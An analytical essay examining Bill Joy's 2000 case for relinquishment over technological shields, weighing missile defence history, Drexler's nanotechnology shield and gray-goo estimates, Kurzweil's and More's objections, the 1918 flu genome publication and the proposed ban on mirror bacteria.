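# Bill Joy's case against technological shields and escape into space

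## What Joy rejected, and the missile-defence comparison

Bill Joy is an American computer scientist who developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and cofounded Sun Microsystems, a computer company where he was chief scientist. In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which warned that three technologies could bring about human extinction: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the molecular scale) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He called them GNR for short and expected them to mature within a few decades. He proposed giving up some kinds of research. He first considered two alternatives, leaving Earth and building technical shields, but dismissed both within a few paragraphs.

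### Joy's argument by elimination

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether people would become robots or fuse with them, which Searle thought impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such ideas science fiction, but he took them seriously coming from Kurzweil. After reading part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he felt sure it understated the dangers. The next summer he began to worry about nanotechnology too. Physicists had earlier persuaded him that it might never work, or at least not soon, but the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, was now practical. Joy reread Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*,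 which had first excited him about the field, and this time some of Drexler's proposed safeguards struck him as naive.

Two properties of the GNR technologies troubled Joy most. One is self-replication, the ability of an organism or machine to copy itself. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, "but one bot can become many." The other is that destruction would require little besides knowledge. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activity. Joy expected that small groups or even individuals could misuse GNR without rare materials or large facilities, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". But he told Casey Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that he worried less about a James Bond megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody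 foresaw.

Cheap and widely known methods increase the number of releases a shield must stop, and self-replication increases the harm done by any it misses.

Joy cited some grim estimates before considering possible answers. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, a self-confessed optimist, gave humanity only a "better than even chance" of surviving. Joy reported that some serious people wanted to move beyond Earth as quickly as possible, but he objected that most people would stay behind and that the dangers might follow the settlers. He then considered technological shields. He judged these possibilities "either undesirable or unachievable or both" and wrote that relinquishment was the only realistic alternative he could see.

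Relinquishment means limiting the development of dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy's model was the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to stop developing biological weapons. He also pointed to the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), because companies develop these technologies for sale and their civilian and military uses are hard to separate. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and have the courage to blow the whistle. The Register, in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, doubted that such a regime was practical.

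Joy's argument by elimination depends on his three options being the only ones, but he gave no reason to think they were. He did not consider combining them, for example by halting one dangerous design while a defence against it matures. Kurzweil later proposed something similar. Joy also judged the option he favoured more leniently than the others, since he called verification a difficult problem but not an unsolvable one, and did not allow that the problems with shields might be solvable too.

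### Two claims about shields

Joy first discussed missile defence and Drexler's proposal for a nanotechnological immune system, which he feared would attack the biosphere it guarded. He then gave a more general verdict on shields. He wrote that robotics and genetic engineering are "too powerful to be shielded against in the time frame of interest", and that even if shields were possible, the side effects of developing them "would be at least as dangerous" as the threats.

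Either claim, if true, is enough to defeat a plan that relies on shields. A defence is useless if it arrives after the catastrophe, however safe it may be, and is no gain if it arrives on time but brings an equal danger of its own. But the two claims need quite different evidence, and it is easy to mistake support for one as support for the other.

The timing claim is a forecast that needs a date for the danger, a date for the defence, and some idea of how good the defence has to be. Joy never defined the "time frame of interest", but elsewhere in the essay he wrote that the breakthrough to assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, and that intelligent robots were possible by 2030. He gave no comparable date for a shield against either. The claim also weakens if the danger comes late, because defenders then have longer to prepare. If relinquishment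 even partly succeeded in delaying the dangerous technology, it would improve the prospects of the shields that Joy rejected.

Extra time does not by itself answer the claim that the side effects of work on a shield would be "at least as dangerous" as the original threat. Supporting that claim requires a mechanism by which the work does harm and an estimate of how that harm compares with the threat. Real but smaller hazards would not be enough. Joy named a mechanism for nanotechnology and, through a quotation, one for missile defence. For robotics and genetic engineering he wrote only that "similar difficulties apply".

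### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Joy's only historical example of a shield was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) asked Americans to imagine a country that could destroy ballistic missiles before they reached its soil or that of its allies, and that no longer had to rely on the threat of instant retaliation. He called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". But he also said that the task might not be finished by the end of the century, that it would probably take decades, and that defensive systems had limitations. That day he ordered a plan for long-term research and development.

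Reagan gave the speech without a design for the defence. He wrote in a 1984 letter that he had "no idea what the nature of such a defense might be", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (2018). Scientists considered lasers in space and on the ground, an X-ray laser on a satellite, which proved ineffective, and later "Brilliant Pebbles", small missiles to be launched from space. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed the aim to defending against limited strikes, and on 13 May 1993 President Clinton's defence secretary, Les Aspin, renamed the organisation in charge, according to the encyclopedia article *The Strategic Defense Initiative*. No government ever formally cancelled the programme. The Heritage Foundation praised SDI's technical advances in its *2026 Index of US Military Strength* but conceded that the United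 States "stopped far short of this goal".

Little has changed since. The American Physical Society, in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), concluded that nobody had yet shown any missile defence to be effective against realistic intercontinental threats. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), estimated that a system like the one President Trump ordered in 2025 would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to Breaking Defense, the office warned that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could still overwhelm it.

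Joy relied on the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke rather than going into this history himself. Clarke had been privy to discussions of SDI and wrote about it in the journal *Science* in June 1998. In the passage Joy quotes, Clarke allowed that local defences that let through "a few percent" of ballistic missiles might be possible at vast expense, but he called a national umbrella nonsense. He recalled that the physicist Luis Alvarez had described the advocates of such schemes as "very bright guys with no common sense". Clarke suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but expected the technology to yield, as a by-product, weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles.

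Alvarez's remark reaches Joy's readers at third hand and contains no argument. Clarke's concession carries more weight because it bears on both of Joy's claims: a century is too long to wait if the danger is due by 2030, and the by-product weapons would be worse than the original threat. But the concession is a guess, as Clarke acknowledged, and it counts against the idea that defence is impossible in principle. Clarke's side effect also differs from the one Joy feared in nanotechnology. Clarke expected the builders of a total defence to acquire new means of attack along the way, whereas Joy feared that the shield itself would go wrong, so evidence for one danger is not evidence for the other.

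SDI offers some evidence about the side effects of shields, which Joy did not use. When the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, saw an advance copy of Reagan's speech, he reportedly replied that the Americans would be opening "a new phase in the arms race". In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched Polyus, a spacecraft with a laser and a missile system for shooting down SDI components in orbit. Polyus broke apart before reaching orbit, but the Soviet Union had already built a weapon against a shield that did not yet exist. According to the American Physical Society, a defence against nuclear missiles protects decisively only once it is nearly perfect, while its harmful strategic effects begin immediately.

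SDI helped to wreck the Reykjavik summit in 1986, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also describes it as a key point in the negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty eliminating short-range and intermediate-range nuclear missiles. This history supports a weak form of Joy's claim, that work on a shield can do harm before the shield protects anyone, though the harm was far smaller than the nuclear war Reagan wanted to prevent.

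### How much gets through

If an enemy launched 10,000 warheads and the defence let through 3 percent, in line with Clarke's "few percent", 300 would land. Three percent is generous to the defence, since Clarke was speaking of local systems. By the American Physical Society's estimate, a single warhead over a major city could kill a million people. Joy told Walker in an interview that offence has the advantage because "defense has to be perfect". He said the same of biotechnology, where a defender would need a perfect immune system against both known and unknown viruses, which he called impossible.

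With GNR, the releases might come one at a time, over years and from many sources. Let *p* be the probability that a shield stops any one release, and let *n* be the number of releases. If the outcomes are independent, the shield stops all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so at least one release would probably get through. The table gives the chance of stopping every release for a few other values.

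| Chance of stopping each release | 10 releases | 100 releases | 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In one respect, the missile comparison makes shields against replicators look more effective than they would be. A missile that gets through destroys one target, but a surviving replicator can multiply. If each machine makes one copy of itself in every round, one becomes 1,024 after ten rounds and more than a billion after thirty.

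The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that releases are independent. A shield with a blind spot for one design will miss every copy of that design, so a hundred releases may fail or succeed together. Defenders may also learn from their first miss. Joy did not estimate *n*, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. The same arithmetic applies to his own remedy, relinquishment. Inspectors who catch each forbidden project with probability 0.99 have only a 37 percent chance of catching all of a hundred such projects, so relinquishment also fails if the standard is perfection.

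### What happens after a miss

Missiles and replicators differ in what happens after one gets past the first line of defence. An intercontinental missile from North Korea would reach Boston in about 40 minutes. The American Physical Society divides such a flight into three to five minutes while the engines burn, about 20 to 30 minutes of coasting through space, and less than a minute of re-entry. The defender has a handful of chances to intercept the missile in that time, and once it explodes there is nothing left to intercept.

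A single escaped replicator, by contrast, has done almost no harm yet. The harm comes from its descendants, and a defence can attack every generation of them. Suppose each replicator copies itself once per replication time τ, and the defence destroys a fraction *f* of the population in the same period. The population then changes by a factor of 2(1 − *f*) per τ, so it shrinks whenever *f* is greater than one half. At *f* = 0.6 the factor is 0.8, and about a tenth of the outbreak is left after ten replication times. A missile defence that stopped 60 percent of warheads would be a disaster, but destroying 60 percent of replicators in each replication time is enough to defeat an outbreak, so Joy's remark that defence has to be perfect does not apply to replicators.

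Another difference depends on whether the replicators are released deliberately. Lamb and Grego (2026) write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that a defence against Russia or China would face sophisticated countermeasures, dozens of decoys, salvo tactics, and delivery systems designed specifically to defeat it. A terrorist with a replicator might try similar tricks. In a laboratory accident, which Joy said he feared more, nobody would be trying to fool the shield.

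The defender's task is still hard. The condition *f* > ½ has to hold as the outbreak grows, and a defence of fixed size that can destroy most of a thousand replicators may destroy only a tiny fraction of a billion. Joy quotes Drexler's warning that tough artificial bacteria could reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days". That is far longer than 40 minutes, but the defenders would have to notice the escape and then field a force that could grow as fast as the replicators.

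## A nanotechnology shield and the risk that it attacks the biosphere

Gray goo is the scenario in which nanotechnological replicators escape and turn the living world into copies of themselves. The replicators need not be gray or gooey. Drexler explained in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that the name stresses that something able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass. He described two versions of the scenario. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants and cover the ground with inedible foliage. Artificial bacteria could outcompete real ones and consume almost anything. Real bacteria live on whatever dissolves in the water around them, but Drexler expected assembler-built ones to work dry and attack solids.

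### What Drexler proposed

Drexler expected a period of danger before any shield existed, because a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system able to stop it, "just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system". He therefore began with ways to delay dangerous replicators. Whoever built the first assemblers could give replicators a counter that stops them after a fixed number of copies, or make them depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. The public would get limited assemblers, which make only approved products. Researchers would get sealed, thumb-sized laboratories, each with a workspace no wider than a human hair and a charge that burns the contents if anybody breaks in. Drexler did not expect these measures to last, because somebody would eventually develop replicators independently, and only policing on a totalitarian scale could prevent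 that indefinitely.

He proposed the active shield for that later world. Its nanomachines would act somewhat like white blood cells and fight dangerous replicators of every kind. He offered no design and admitted that "we cannot yet describe either threats or shields with any accuracy". He therefore left open how a defender would detect a replicator, tell it from a harmless machine or a living cell, and disable it.

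He did propose a way to develop one. Engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would build threats and shields and pit them against each other inside the sealed laboratories. Promising shields would then be tested in Earthlike environments in space. He based his optimism mostly on biology. Cells cut up invading viruses with enzymes, bodies destroy bacteria with white blood cells, and such defences still work after a billion years, although he granted that failures have been common. He added that defenders fight on home ground, with prepared positions and stockpiles. And if the leading power had automated engineers a million times faster than human ones, they could do a million years of design work on the shield in one year.

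Drexler came closer to describing a mechanism in his next chapter, but for a shield against missiles. It would sense a launch, assess whether it looked like a first strike, and try to destroy the missiles. He wanted it to fire only at massive flights and to treat all sides alike. No general would have day-to-day command of it, and other countries could inspect the key components. These safeguards do not carry over well to a shield against replicators. A missile shield can wait until it detects something as distinctive as a thousand missiles in flight, but a replicator shield has to act while the outbreak is tiny and is among living things or inside them.

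### The autoimmune objection

Joy wrote that "nothing could prevent" Drexler's shield from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere. He did not say what would set off such an attack or how likely it was. In a footnote to the passage, he argued that the threat of lawsuits cannot control the risk because no developer could ever pay for the destruction of the biosphere. That problem applies to anyone who works on nanotechnology and is not evidence that a shield would go wrong.

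Kurzweil replied in 2006 that people are better off with an immune system even though some of them get autoimmune diseases. This is a fair answer to Joy's claim that "nothing could prevent" a shield from attacking the biosphere, since a defence can be worth having even if it sometimes attacks what it protects. But the comparison fails on scale, because an autoimmune disease can kill only the patient who has it, while a single shield covering the whole planet could kill everyone the first time it failed badly. Human immunity also evolved over a very long time, as people with the worst versions died. Nobody can develop a planetary shield that way, so Drexler's trials in sealed laboratories and in space would have to eliminate the bad designs instead.

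A shield's value depends on how the danger it poses compares with the danger it reduces. Suppose the chance of a fatal outbreak is 10 percent without a shield and 1 percent with one. The shield then improves the odds of survival as long as the chance that it destroys the biosphere is below about 9 percent. Joy's statement that "nothing could prevent" a shield from attacking the biosphere establishes only that this chance is above zero. He also claims more broadly that the side effects of shields would be at least as dangerous as the threats. That would put the chance at 10 percent or more in this example, but he gave no estimate.

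Drexler continued to favour going ahead with nanotechnology. In 1986 he had argued that local bans on research would let someone else take the lead and that a verifiable worldwide ban was almost impossible, though he saw a use for selective delays while defences caught up. McCullagh (2003), in *Eric Drexler on nanotechnology warnings, "nightmare dreams"*, reproduced an open letter in which Drexler told the chemist Richard Smalley that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies "imperative". Drexler was writing about whether assemblers are possible, and he did not address Joy's point about autoimmunity in the letter.

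According to Kurzweil, Drexler also came to argue that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. If that is right, industry has no reason to build machines that could escape, and the accident Joy feared becomes much less likely. A related idea is the broadcast architecture, in which replicators receive their instructions from a transmitter instead of carrying them, so copying stops when the signal stops. Neither idea protects against someone who deliberately builds a replicator that can live in the wild.

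### How much warning an outbreak would give

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, quantified the threat. Freitas, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, cited Joy's essay at the start as one of the discussions that made such an analysis necessary. He estimated that the simplest machine able to live off biomass would have about 70 million atoms and replicate in about 100 seconds, whereas the fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes per generation and can digest only certain foods. If nothing slowed it down, one such machine could convert the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

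Replicators drifting on the wind from a single site would need about a month to reach the whole globe, but from 10,000 evenly spaced sites they would need only six hours. Distance would therefore leave time to respond to a laboratory accident, but very little to respond to a well-prepared attacker. Freitas also thought a machine able to eat all kinds of living matter was highly unlikely to arise by accident.

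Heat is a tighter limit. Drexler estimated that ordinary molecular manufacturing would give off about 100 megajoules (MJ) for every kilogram it builds. From that figure, Freitas calculated that the replicators would release about 5 × 10²³ joules in their last doubling. The Earth can shed extra heat only by growing warmer, and in his simplified model a planet 4°C warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun. At that rate, it would need 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months, to shed the heat. Freitas chose 4°C because he thought about that much warming would be detected immediately. Faster replicators would give off heat more quickly and be detected sooner.

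The time for the last doubling is directly proportional to the heat released per kilogram. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ per kilogram possible in theory. At that figure the last doubling would take about 14 hours, though Freitas knew of no design that efficient. These are his results for three levels of warming, converted from seconds.

| Heat per kilogram built | Last doubling, 4°C warmer | Last doubling, 19°C warmer | Last doubling, at water's boiling point |
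|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | 20 months | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

The 20-month figure applies only to an outbreak that somebody has designed to stay hidden. The programmer Hal Finney made this point within weeks of the paper in a mailing-list post, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He called the scenario absurd because people would notice the loss of New York whether or not the planet had warmed by four degrees. He took more seriously a case in which Freitas let the planet warm by 19°C and the last 17 doublings took about seven months. But Finney noted that at 10 MJ per kilogram, those doublings would take three weeks. That energy figure is only modestly better than that of plants, which by Freitas's figures give off about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix.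 Freitas justified his higher number by arguing that early designs would probably be wasteful, especially if they had to digest every kind of living matter. This is plausible for the first replicators but gives little reason to expect later ones to be as wasteful.

Airborne replicators that take carbon from carbon dioxide and power from sunlight give the shortest warning in the paper. With a τ of about 46 minutes, they would block 1 percent of sunlight in a little under two days, enough for instruments to detect, and darken the sky completely 3.5 hours later. Freitas's defenders, microscopic robots that drag fine nets down through the atmosphere, need about 24 hours for one sweep, so the sky would go dark before they finished. He pointed out that the darkness would then deprive the replicators of power. Their growth would stop being exponential, and they would need another 72 days to use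 up the carbon in the air, which would give the defenders time to catch up.

He also sketched a sweep that takes only 15 minutes, but it needs 10,000 times as much net, or about 44 million tonnes. Better dust monitors might detect the outbreak at a hundred-millionth of its full size. By his growth formula, that would give about 14 hours of warning instead of 3.5, which is still less time than one ordinary sweep takes.

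### Whether the shield could come in time

Finney's main complaint was that Freitas had treated detection as the hard part. To protect the whole biosphere, Freitas imagined about 10²¹ nanorobots entering every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth roughly once a year and spending 100 seconds in each. They would take up only about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, around 0.1 percent of the power humanity generated at the time. Finney considered this one of the most sophisticated applications of nanotechnology imaginable, and he wrote that "gray goo could have wiped out the world ten times over" before anybody could build it. He also found it odd to use such advanced robots against replicators less efficient than grass.

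Robert Bradbury, who had commented on Freitas's drafts, replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury, 2000). He argued that the first line of defence needs no nanotechnology, because existing heat sensors could find very small hot spots and governments could launch infrared telescopes and point them at the Earth. He added that efficient replicators would take a very long time to develop and would have to run more slowly to be much more efficient than plants. He suggested destroying replicators with particle beams or even a propane torch, since diamond burns in air.

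Simple arithmetic supports part of this. A kilogram of replicators that rebuilds its own mass every 100 seconds at 100 MJ per kilogram gives off a megawatt, a conspicuous hot spot. At 0.1 MJ per kilogram it gives off a kilowatt, about as much as an electric heater. Bradbury's satellites therefore depend on the attacker's replicators being inefficient, as does Freitas's 20-month figure. Bradbury's torch also has to reach every machine. The novelist John Robert Marlow warned that if an outbreak were hit with nuclear weapons, the blast could carry a single replicator elsewhere and start the outbreak again.

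Bradbury's post also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about AI, who sided with Finney. Yudkowsky doubted that military replicators would wait for a net to sweep them up, and asked why they could not detect the sentries and hide. Bradbury replied that at this scale detecting something usually means touching it, so each side finds the other at the same moment, and the defender can then signal for reinforcements. This works if reinforcements are nearby, which again requires a large force already in place.

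To close the gap between threat and shield, Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in nonbiological hardware, by which he meant autonomous replicators that forage for themselves. Biological work, computer simulations and a long-term research programme on defences would continue, and satellites would watch the Earth's surface in infrared. Joy left out this combination of ban and defence. Yudkowsky objected that a moratorium would draw attention and might lead to a ban on all nanotechnology, and he preferred voluntary guidelines. Bradbury thought a general ban unworkable because the materials are too common, but he favoured binding rules like those for genetic research. The moratorium has the same weakness as Joy's relinquishment, because both depend on somebody catching the people who ignore them.

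### Whether the defenders must replicate

Freitas wanted defenders that cannot copy themselves. Governments would build them in advance, station them around the world and release them at the first sign of trouble. To hold an outbreak level, he calculated, they need

defender mass ≥ (*t* ÷ τ) × replicator mass,

where *t* is the time a defender takes to find and disable one replicator. If *t* is 10 seconds and τ is 100, each defender disables ten replicators in the time that each replicator makes one copy. Defenders with a tenth of the replicators' mass are then enough, assuming machines of equal size.

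Freitas expected *t* to be much shorter than τ, but *t* includes the time spent searching for a replicator. His monitors spend 100 seconds on each cell. If one cell in ten contains a replicator, a defender working alone needs about 1,000 seconds to find one, and the defenders then need ten times the replicators' mass. Because an outbreak keeps doubling, a defensive force that cannot grow must be large enough from the start to handle the largest outbreak it will ever face.

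That is a strong reason to let the defenders replicate, and Kurzweil eventually accepted that they would have to. In *The Superswarm Option*, Marlow (2004) described an extreme version, a swarm that fills the air, the oceans and the ground. Every machine constantly signals that all is well, and if the signals in some area fade, neighbouring machines attack and multiply. Marlow conceded that the swarm could not exist before the threat did, and that if it went wrong on a large scale "there will be no stopping it".

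How much of Joy's objection survives depends on whether the defending machines can replicate. Isolated mistakes would do little harm in either case. Freitas's monitors, which do not replicate, would make about 3 × 10²⁶ inspections a year, and if they wrongly destroyed one cell in a billion, the biosphere would lose a billionth of its cells. The danger is a fault that all the machines share. If every monitor began to destroy each cell it entered, together they would destroy the biosphere in about a year, the time they take to inspect it. Giving up replication therefore does not remove Joy's worry, but people would have months to respond, and the machines could not replace their losses. Replicating defenders that could no longer distinguish their targets from living cells would be gray goo. They could spread as fast as the replicators they were built to stop, and a few survivors would be enough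 to start the spread again.

A more recent proposal tries to avoid the shared fault by using many shields. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, from the Foresight Institute, the nonprofit that Drexler chaired in 2003, describes a network of separately controlled shields that monitor one another and the outside world. If one part became a threat, the others would jointly shut it down. Sensors would keep their data encrypted and reveal it only when they detected something on an agreed list of dangers.

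This protects against the capture or breakdown of one shield, but it protects less against a mistake that all of them share. The Foresight Institute wants every country to deploy its shields at the same time under a common set of open-source rules. If those rules misclassify some living thing as a threat, every shield will attack it and none will stop the others. Drexler had already recommended several independent designs in 1986, writing that a dozen redundant parts are useless if they share a fatal design error.

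The politics may be even harder. The Foresight Institute admits to a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". It also expects that a country that believes a rival is about to deploy a shield first will have a reason to attack beforehand, and it has "no simple answer" to this.

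## Shields against engineered disease and intelligent machines

Joy gave separate reasons for doubting shields against missiles and against nanomachines. For disease and intelligent machines he wrote only that "similar difficulties apply", which is not obvious. Drexler's active shield would work everywhere at once, and a shared fault could make it attack the whole biosphere. A doctor gives a vaccine to one patient at a time, and regulators can test it first and withdraw it if it does harm. Joy's autoimmune objection therefore has little force against medicine. He would have to argue instead that defences would come too late, or that the research behind them would create the danger.

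### Kurzweil's case for defence

Kurzweil shared Joy's fears but objected to his remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he wrote that he often ended up defending Joy when other people called the dangers unfeasible. He argued that nanotechnology is where miniaturisation leads, and that so many separate projects contribute to it that nobody could shut it down. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told Congress that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up essentially all technology, which only a totalitarian state could enforce.

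He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground. Responsible researchers would stop, leaving terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. People with cancer would also go without treatments the research might have produced.

Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up specific dangerous designs but not the whole field. One example was a Foresight Institute guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions, which would force designers to use the broadcast architecture. He wanted regulators, police surveillance and "immune" responses tailored to each technology to deal with whatever these rules failed to prevent. But he admitted that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own genes. Protection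 against engineered disease would therefore have to rely more on defences.

The argument that bans drive research underground is strongest where defenders need the same tools as attackers. Nobody can develop antiviral drugs without virology, so a ban on virology would mostly hurt defenders. The argument is weaker against a narrow ban on a design that no defender needs. Terrorists can ignore a narrow ban as easily as a broad one, but it hinders defenders less. The biological weapons treaty that Joy admired was a narrow ban, since it left medical microbiology alone. The Soviet Union nevertheless signed it and then secretly ran a large weapons programme.

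Joy may not have wanted bans as broad as the ones Kurzweil attacked. He wrote of limiting "certain kinds of knowledge" and never listed the fields he would close. Kurzweil said that any disagreement between them was over the "granularity" of relinquishment.

Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, accepted Kurzweil's list of protections in their published exchange, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, but called them "partial remedies". He took comfort in his belief that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant. A constant ratio offers little comfort if each evil person can do more harm than before, which was Joy's complaint about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR).

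### More's objection to relinquishment

The philosopher Max More went further than Kurzweil in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute was transhumanist, meaning it favoured using technology to overcome human limitations. More called relinquishment unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. If only the responsible countries stopped, he wrote, they would be disarming unilaterally. He expected reckless developers to refuse even Kurzweil's narrower form of relinquishment, and concluded that open societies should speed up their own research and concentrate on protections.

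More also called relinquishment unethical. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and could bring an infinite reward. In More's view, Joy made relinquishment look like a good bet by ignoring the illness and early death that billions of people would suffer under it. He added that even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, it might still be the wrong choice, because survival alone is not enough.

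The complaint that Joy said little about what people would lose is fair. But anyone who would accept a higher risk of extinction for the sake of progress disagrees with Joy about values, and evidence about shields can't settle that disagreement. The point about disarmament holds only if having a technology helps a country defend itself against it. This is true of antiviral research, but a stock of dangerous replicators gives no protection against somebody else's. More also declined to discuss genetic engineering, which he thought an "insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. But Kurzweil soon told Congress that engineered disease was the most immediate danger.

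### Defending against engineered disease

Kurzweil complained in 2003 that regulation slows the scientists working on defences against engineered pathogens but not the terrorists who would make them. The scientists need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration at every step, and they cannot ethically test their treatments by exposing people to lethal agents. Kurzweil wanted regulators to accept animal studies and simulations instead, though he thought that even this would not speed things up enough. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he also called for a worldwide programme to test random blood samples for unknown pathogens.

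Joy had said that defenders would need a perfect immune system against known and unknown viruses. But a defence against a contagious disease, like one against replicators, can work without being perfect. Suppose each infected person infects *R* others, and a defence prevents a fraction *f* of those infections. Each case then leads to *R*(1 − *f*) new ones, and the epidemic shrinks if

*f* > 1 − 1/*R*.

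The defence has to prevent half of all infections at *R* = 2 and three-quarters at *R* = 4. Joy's case was stronger for unknown viruses, because a drug or vaccine that does not yet exist cannot prevent infections. If cases double every five days, there will be about a thousand times as many after a 50-day delay in approving a treatment. That supports Kurzweil's emphasis on monitoring and fast approval, but it also shows how quickly a defence has to be ready.

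The two men agreed on a good deal when scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people. The US government published the full genome in GenBank, a public database, as the journal *Science* required for publishing the research. In *A recipe for destruction*, published in the *New York Times* on 17 October, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the decision "extremely foolish". They argued that the genome was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, because a bomb builder also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, while someone with the genome could add the virus's eight genes to an ordinary flu strain. They estimated that a bomb in a city could kill up to a million people, and a highly contagious virus tens of millions or more.

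Kurzweil and Joy suggested that scientists publish particular findings, such as a mutation that may help explain the virus's virulence, but share the full sequence only under security assurances. They also called for international agreements to limit such publications. The Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* quotes their call for "a new Manhattan Project to develop specific defenses" against viral threats.

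Joy was now asking for shields in a field where he had thought them hopeless, and Kurzweil was asking scientists to withhold knowledge. The op-ed also describes a better example of Joy's claim about side effects than any in his essay. Supporters of publication said the reconstruction would help scientists detect and fight future pandemics, so work intended partly as a defence had produced what Kurzweil and Joy regarded as the design of a weapon. Whether the weapon was "at least as dangerous" as the pandemics depends on how likely somebody was to use it, which Kurzweil and Joy did not estimate. Nobody is known to have released the virus since.

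### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a more recent case that comes closer to Joy's fear of a threat too powerful to shield against. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds DNA and RNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It could not evolve from existing life, but scientists might one day build one.

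In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), which warned against creating mirror bacteria. They argued that immune systems rely on molecular shape to recognise and attack bacteria, so they would probably respond weakly to mirror ones. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Finding food would not be a serious obstacle, since common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

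They considered several shields, including mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria. Their objection was that nobody could deploy these throughout the world's ecosystems fast enough while the bacteria spread and evolved, not that the shields would fail to work. The condition *f* > 1 − 1/*R* helps somewhat when defenders can reach most of the people who might be infected, but much less when the infection lives in soil and wild plants, because patients cured by a mirror antibiotic would keep encountering the same bacteria outdoors.

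Adamala and colleagues also examined a safeguard much like Drexler's synthetic "vitamin". Evolution or human error could defeat it. Even if it held, they thought somebody could deliberately remove it with comparative ease. So they advised against making mirror bacteria at all. The benefits looked small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways.

Their proposed ban was narrow. They wanted to forbid research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They recommended no new restrictions on mirror-molecule drugs and thought most work on synthetic cells should continue. They also suggested research on detection and countermeasures that did not involve building the bacteria, because a defence might still give some local protection. They agreed with Joy that a shield could not be relied on, but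 their remedy was Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a mirror bacterium would be a meaningfully worse human pathogen than the original, and pointed out that people make antibodies against many unnatural substances. This is a reasonable doubt about one part of the argument, but it does not address crops or wildlife, and Adamala and colleagues were worried about the steps that trigger antibody production as well as the antibodies themselves. They admitted that their analysis was uncertain and said that most of them had started out sceptical.

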